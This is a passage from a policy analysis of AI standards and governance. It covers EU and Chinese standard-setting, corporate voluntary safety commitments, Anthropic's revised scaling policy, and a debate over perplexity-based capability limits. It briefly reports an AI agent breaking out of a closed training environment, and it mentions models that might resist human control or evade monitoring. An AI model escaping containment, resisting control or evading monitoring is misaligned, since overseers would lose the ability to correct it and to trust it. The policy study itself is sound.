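A headcount also hides disagreements within industry. A Google engineer and an engineer at a start-up that builds on Google's model both count as industry, but the start-up may want a standard that makes Google disclose more. JTC 21 keeps its working drafts confidential until the public enquiry, so outsiders cannot tell which side won, and most claims about particular clauses do not meet the first level of proof.

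These committees have good reason to include company experts. Without them, a committee could easily write a requirement that nobody can meet, like the one on training data in the CAC's 2023 draft. Companies are also the main users of the finished standards.

Corporate Europe Observatory wanted JTC 21 to follow the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that this would exclude every provider of AI systems. That justifies letting companies take part, but it is a poor reason to keep their names secret, because the committee could publish each expert's employer and each consultant's clients without excluding anyone.

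The Commission replied that the standards bodies are private organisations and that releasing their working papers would harm their commercial interests. The Ombudsman's April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, pointed out that the EU's highest court had ruled only on access to finished standards, not on whether the public should also see minutes and lists of participants. On 25 November the European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case without finding maladministration but still asked the Commission for more transparency, according to *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

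### The Chinese standard in four versions

TC260's generative AI standard is easier to study than JTC 21's work because the committee published two drafts and two finished texts. A drafting group started in June 2023, a month before the CAC completed the measures the standard supports. The first public draft, which CSET translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*, came out in October 2023. TC260 issued the technical document, TC260-003, in February 2024 and a draft national standard that May. The final national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, came out in April 2025 and took effect on 1 November.

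| Subject | What changed | Effect on strictness |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of training data | The October 2023 draft told companies to blacklist any source with more than 5 percent illegal or "unhealthy" content. The final text has no blacklist, but companies must check each source before and after collecting data and may not use one above 5 percent | Little change |
| Unlawful training data | The October draft banned information that cybersecurity laws require companies to block. The February 2024 document extended the ban to information blocked under cybersecurity *policies*. The main requirements of 2025 have no such clause, but companies must filter illegal content out of all data | Stricter, then looser |
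| Supply chain | The February document added a security assessment of the hardware and software underneath a model. The main requirements of 2025 leave it out | Stricter, then looser |
| Foundation models | The February document allowed public services to use third-party models only if the authorities had registered them. The May 2024 draft dropped this rule, and it did not return | Looser |
| Training on users' input | The October draft required users' permission in advance. The February document required only an easy way to opt out | Looser |
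| Users who enter illegal material | The February document told companies to suspend the service after three such entries in a row or five in a day. From May 2024, companies could set their own limit | Looser |
| Assessment | The final text gives detailed test methods, with an expected result and a pass-or-fail rule | Clearer checks |

The rule on foundation models is the best evidence of industry influence. Many Chinese start-ups had built products on Meta's Llama 2, which was not registered in China, so the February rule threatened their business. TC260 dropped the rule from its next draft less than three months later. Geopolitechs attributes the change to substantial questioning from the AI industry and many experts. The case reaches the second level of proof but not the third, because Geopolitechs names no company and quotes no official.

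Some of the companies that helped draft the February document had less to fear from the rule because they had trained their own models. They included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, Zhipu AI, Baichuan, SenseTime and iFlytek, all listed as drafters in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. A ban on unregistered foreign models would have pushed start-ups towards Chinese suppliers like them. This fits the account in which large companies use rules against smaller rivals, but there is no record that any of these companies asked for the ban. Geopolitechs offered another explanation at the time, that the government wanted a "sovereign" Chinese model and feared dependence on American technology.

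Dropping the rule removed a check on the underlying model, but the public kept some protection because a chatbot built on Llama still had to pass its own assessment.

The final text made that assessment more exact. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be free of those risks. Assessors also read at least 4,000 items of each type of training data, such as text or images, and must find at least 96 percent acceptable. Some of these figures are older than the final text, such as the required sizes of the question banks, which did not change between October 2023 and February 2024. In 2025 the drafters added step-by-step instructions for checking contracts, records and samples, which leave a company less room to decide for itself that it has passed. CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter measures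 while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

Of the 31 risks, eight concern violations of core socialist values, nine concern discrimination, and most of the others concern commercial misconduct or harm to individuals' rights. None is about a model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or escaping human control. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, a translation of the May 2024 draft, describes the draft's main purpose as preventing content that the Communist Party objects to.

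Most of the changes in the table therefore have little effect on frontier-model safety. The pass mark would also be far too low for dangers such as help with making a pathogen, where a single useful answer could do enormous harm. The final text does include some security duties that matter for frontier models, such as regular inspections for backdoors (hidden ways to make a model misbehave).

### Why the European standards were late

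China had an interim text for its assessments about eight months after drafting began, and a national standard after 22 months. The EU took much longer. The Commission formally requested standards from CEN and CENELEC in May 2023. It cited the first one, EN 18286:2026 on quality management for high-risk AI, about 41 months later, in October 2026 (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, 2026).

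The standards were originally due by 30 April 2025. In August 2024, JTC 21's chair expected to finish them by the end of 2025. By May 2025, most were scheduled for shortly after August 2026, when the high-risk duties were then supposed to start, according to press reports of an internal timetable.

There was a dispute over whether to use ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, for the AI Act's quality management duty. An expert who sat on both the international and the European committee told Corporate Europe Observatory of a "big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use it. A Microsoft employee who had edited the international text was also the editor of the European one. Adopting ISO/IEC 42001 in Europe would have saved a lot of work for companies already following it.

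The opponents had two objections. The international standard covers how an organisation runs its processes, while the Act regulates products. The standard also defines risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the Act is about risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. If a recruitment tool rejects qualified older applicants, for example, that is a risk to the applicants under the Act. Under the standard's definition, a company could treat it as a possible lawsuit and weigh it against the profit from selling the tool.

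JTC 21 eventually agreed to go through the international text line by line, keep what fitted and write the rest itself. The argument delayed work on quality management by more than a year. The Commission also ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for this part of the Act. If the expert's account is right, the large technology companies did not get the text they wanted.

More than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing closely resembled international ones, and company employees had edited six of the seven international texts for which an editor was listed. The international committee often writes recommendations, because binding requirements cost companies money. JTC 21 needs requirements, because a company cannot show that it complies with the law by following recommendations.

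The delay also had more ordinary causes. The experts are volunteers who need to reach consensus, and few of them draft text. They started work before legislators had finished the Act. When the European Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. European standards bodies had also delivered standards late for laws on medical devices and radio equipment, in which frontier developers had little at stake.

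In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures, asking JTC 21 to have a small group of its active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts so that the standards would be available by the end of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The next month the committee set strict time limits on handling comments, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported. These limits make it harder for a company to stall a draft, but they also give a consumer group with one expert less time to defend its objections. A smaller drafting group has a similar drawback, because each member has more influence over the text.

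Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large technology companies had deliberately slowed JTC 21 to keep the work at the international level. They offered no documentary proof, and ordinary causes could explain most of the delay. But the Commission's proposal of November 2025 would have given companies a strong reason to stall, because it tied the start of the high-risk duties partly to the completion of the standards. A company with employees on JTC 21 could have postponed its own duties by prolonging an argument about a draft.

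Parliament and the Council largely removed that incentive when they chose fixed dates, although legislators could still postpone the duties again.

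## Voluntary commitments and their fate

Frontier developers have made many voluntary commitments since 2023, often at a government's request. A company that ignores its own commitment usually risks only its reputation, whereas one that ignores a technical standard may fail a security assessment or have to prove its compliance in another way. Legislators later turned some of these commitments into law, and companies rewrote others.

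### Three sets of promises

In July 2023 the Biden White House announced eight commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several continents signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more signed later. China's AI Industry Alliance, which a research institute under the industry ministry helps to run, organised a Chinese set of commitments in December 2024. Its 17 signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei.

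| Subject | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | AI Industry Alliance, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Staff and outsiders try to make models misbehave, including on weapons and cyberattacks | Assess severe risks throughout a model's life | Test models for safety, including by simulated attack |
| Security | Protect unreleased model weights | Protect unreleased model weights | Protect data and infrastructure |
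| Publication | Report each model's abilities, limits and safety tests | Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | Disclose safety practices |
| When to stop | No promise | Do not develop or release a model whose risks stay above the company's own thresholds | No promise |

The Seoul signatories made the strongest promise on paper, because they agreed not to build a model at all in the extreme case. But each company sets its own risk thresholds, so it can avoid having to stop by setting them high.

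The White House commitments covered less than they seemed to, because the first seven companies made them only for models more powerful than any then available. This left out GPT-4 and Claude 2. In September 2023, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the signatory's own best model. The companies also said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force.

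### Whether companies kept them

The most detailed audit is by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company runs a programme to detect insider threats. They then searched for documents that each of the 16 companies had itself published by the end of 2024. A company scored a point for each question if these documents showed that the answer was yes.

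The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The top six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon) each scored at least 60 percent, and all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for frontier safety.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17 percent. Eleven of them, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. A zero doesn't prove that a company left its models unprotected. The companies had promised to publish information for only one of the eight commitments, and they may have good reason to keep their defences secret, since thieves could use the details. Some of the eleven also do little model development of their own.

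A high score also doesn't prove that the commitments worked. OpenAI had already asked outside experts to attack GPT-4 before it signed, so it could score points for an existing practice. The White House created no system for checking whether companies kept their commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment on what they did and whether they changed anything because of it. The audit is also nearly two years old and covers none of today's leading models.

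Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies had followed by March 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. At least eight of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments had therefore not published a comparable framework a year after the deadline for doing so. The count does not show whether companies followed the frameworks they published.

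No outside audit of the Chinese commitments is publicly known. A researcher could apply Wang's method to them, but it would again measure only what companies disclose. Chinese developers also have to satisfy regulators before they launch a public service, so it would be hard to tell whether a company ran a test because it had promised to or because the CAC required it.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

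Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy on "if-then" commitments. If a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would need stronger safeguards before going further. The company grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if development moved faster than the safeguards.

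Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that general promise. The table compares it with the earlier versions.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Pause training or release | Delay only in certain situations, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead | Weaker |
| Existing protections against chemical and biological misuse | Required (ASL-3) | Required | None |
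| Protection of model weights against state hackers | Required at a higher level of capability | A recommendation for the whole industry | Weaker |
| Plans for future safeguards | Broad standards, mostly undefined | A public "roadmap" of specific but non-binding goals | More detail, less obligation |
| Reports on risk | No regular assessment of overall risk | Every three to six months, including some models used only internally | Stronger |
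| Public review of those reports by outsiders | None | Required if a model is "highly capable" and the public report leaves out important information | Stronger, but rarely required |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues mainly that one company cannot control the total risk. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

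Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove that they could help someone make a weapon. A long laboratory trial also produced ambiguous results, and more powerful models come out before such studies finish. RAND considered the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic also complained that safety had made little progress in federal politics. In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, it cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

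Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because the declaration could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word. Some concluded that no developer's safety commitments were worth anything. Anthropic's defenders can point out that the promise had been conditional since 2024, when a footnote in the second version of the policy let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. But Anthropic had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and Williams and Freund write that the company failed to correct people who thought this commitment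 was binding.

They were critical at first but came to see the new version more favourably, because they would rather a company admit its limits than retain a promise it would not honour. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to remove from its reports. They also think it could have made promises that are easy to keep whatever competitors do, such as minimum staffing for safety work. They add that other companies might copy the weaker commitments without copying the reports.

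Williams and Freund's most important criticism for lawmakers is that Anthropic's own argument supports regulation. If no company can safely stop alone, only a rule that binds all of them can solve the problem, and Williams and Freund thought Anthropic was not pushing hard enough for one.

OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it revised its framework so that it could adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It also stopped tracking persuasion as a danger under the framework. A government that relied on either company's promise would have had no say in the revision. Companies can also make such changes quickly. Anthropic lists three further versions of its policy between 2 April and 26 May 2026.

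### Promises that became stricter

Other revisions broadened companies' commitments. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangers in its safety framework and expanded its coverage of models that might resist human control.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The company also promised to accept "embedded evaluators", outside specialists who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Some had started work by November, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). This is a much stronger check than the outside review in version 3.0, because an evaluator inside the company can see problems that the company's reports leave out.

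On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. Anthropic had also postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Amodei said the company mainly needed the time to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment, or how reliably it behaves as intended. In September, OpenAI had temporarily stopped training and evaluating its strongest models when an AI agent broke out of a closed training environment.

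OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed work unilaterally after arguing that competition makes this very hard. OpenAI acted after an incident, while Anthropic said that its delay was not a response to one. These delays are better evidence of caution than a policy document, because the companies gave something up by waiting. But the delays were voluntary, and the companies chose how long they lasted.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to leaving that choice to companies. He notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A short delay hurts a leading company less than one trying to catch up, and the leader would gain if its rivals had to slow down too. This doesn't make the delay less useful for safety, but it is a reason to doubt that the company would do the same after losing its lead.

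### Federal arrangements since 2023

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 made part of the voluntary system mandatory. Developers training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to notify the government and share the results of their safety tests. President Trump repealed the order on 20 January 2025. The repeal ended the reporting requirement but, as Wang and colleagues point out, did not cancel the companies' 2023 promises.

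The testing agreements survived, although the companies had no legal duty to take part. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give the US government's AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. Later that year, the institute and its British counterpart tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The institute kept working with both companies under its new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In 2025 its staff found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

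The June 2026 order extended this approach by asking companies for early access to new models. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord.

The signatories agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* mentions both internal and external audits, and reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police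 yourselves".

Since January 2025, the federal government has obtained broader promises from fewer companies, but it has lost the power to demand test results. Measured by the five aspects of strictness, the accord adds to what companies say they will do and to the checks they say they will accept, but it creates no penalty for breaking those promises.

### Do promises delay laws or shape them?

Critics such as Yew and Judge expect voluntary commitments to make legislation look unnecessary. Anthropic, by contrast, wrote in its February announcement that it had hoped other companies would copy its framework and that such policies would become industry standards or inform laws.

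There is good evidence that some voluntary commitments became a template for later rules. Anthropic published its safety framework two years before SB 53 made such frameworks compulsory for large developers in California. New York's RAISE Act and the EU code of practice include similar requirements. Anthropic says the principles behind these voluntary frameworks informed all three, and Williams and Freund, who have less reason to praise the company, also call the frameworks a foundation for those rules. This evidence meets the second level of proof. It would meet the third if the drafters said they had used a particular company's framework.

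California and New York wrote some of the companies' voluntary commitments into law, but neither adopted the promise to stop if safeguards were inadequate, which could have burdened the companies most. Five months after SB 53 passed, Anthropic removed its general promise to pause. The voluntary commitments therefore helped to establish duties that leading companies already found manageable.

A law based on a company's own promises also gives the company a reason to promise less. Anthropic now has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations, alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Separating the two is practical because legal definitions of catastrophic risk differ from the company's own. It may also let the company miss a goal in its voluntary roadmap without breaking the law.

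The evidence that voluntary commitments delay legislation comes mostly from Washington. More than three years after the first White House commitments, Congress has not passed a frontier safety law. The vice president presented the September accord as an alternative to regulation, which is direct evidence that at least one senior official treats commitments as a substitute for law. OpenAI also asked California to accept a federal testing agreement in place of the state's own rules, but legislators refused.

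Congress might not have acted even if companies had made no promises. In June 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency laws and similar measures were not enough but "have felt like all that was possible". If he was right about what was politically possible, the promises filled a gap in regulation that they had not caused. But this explanation also serves Amodei's interests, because it excuses his company for not asking for more.

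*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and describes voluntary commitments as the system that operates in practice for the most capable models. Rost also rates their design the weakest of the six, though the ratings are one person's judgement. The EU's new enforcement powers have since made it less true that voluntary commitments are the operating system, but that description still fits the federal position in the United States well.

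What officials already want seems to determine whether a voluntary commitment delays a law or becomes one. State legislators who wanted a safety law started from the frameworks, which companies could hardly call unworkable, while a White House that wanted light regulation used the same kind of promise as a reason to go no further. This fits the state-direction account better than the idea that voluntary commitments always have the same effect.

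Amodei now wants to turn some of his company's newer promises into federal law. His November essay proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace for frontier AI development as a whole. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which he says that states should remain free to go further in most areas and that compliance should not protect companies from liability. The proposal goes well beyond the federal transparency standard he requested in 2025 and partly answers Williams and Freund's complaint that Anthropic was asking for too little.

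### A limit on how capable models may become

OpenAI made its own proposal on the day Amodei announced the delay. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable "superintelligence" becomes relative to people, although they also consider it imperative to keep building smarter AI. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman argue that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies are not left behind, which is close to the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its pause.

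A limit needs a way to measure capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested one a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. His measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to estimate the probability of each next piece of text. If *p* is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, then:

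- loss = the average of −ln *p* over the whole text;
- perplexity = *e* raised to the power of the loss.

A model that always gave the correct piece a probability of one quarter would have a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Better models have lower scores.

As developers learn to train more efficiently, they can build a stronger model with the same number of operations. A limit based on perplexity would reflect that improvement, unlike the thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 operations in existing laws. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment making this point from an employee of the evaluation group METR, who doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure.

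Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published his company's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three problems with using loss as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news article, gives the details:

- **Loss misses later training.** After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on tasks such as coding. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit would have stopped the weaker model first.
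- **Companies could cheat.** A developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable.
- **It could push work in a riskier direction.** If a limit covered only pretraining, companies would do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and found evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

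Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures relate more directly to the dangers a limit is meant to prevent. But they depend on tests, and Anthropic had cited the ambiguity of such tests when it gave up its promise to pause.

The exchange shows why governments want companies' expertise, because regulators could not have compared loss with ability across these models until OpenAI published figures it had kept secret. A technical choice can also favour one company, since a limit on pretraining would matter less to a developer that relied more on reinforcement learning. There is no evidence that either company chose its position for this reason, and Kaplan's objection would lead to a broader limit, not a looser one.

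OpenAI's proposal is much weaker as a rule than as a measurement. OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's post, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too dismissive of the principle that developers should prove their safeguards first, but it fairly describes what OpenAI has promised so far.

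Checking would be difficult even if the companies agreed on a number. Loss depends on the test text, so every developer would have to use the same text. An inspector would also need the model as it was before reinforcement learning, which companies rarely release. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic has accepted could do this work, but only at companies that let them in.
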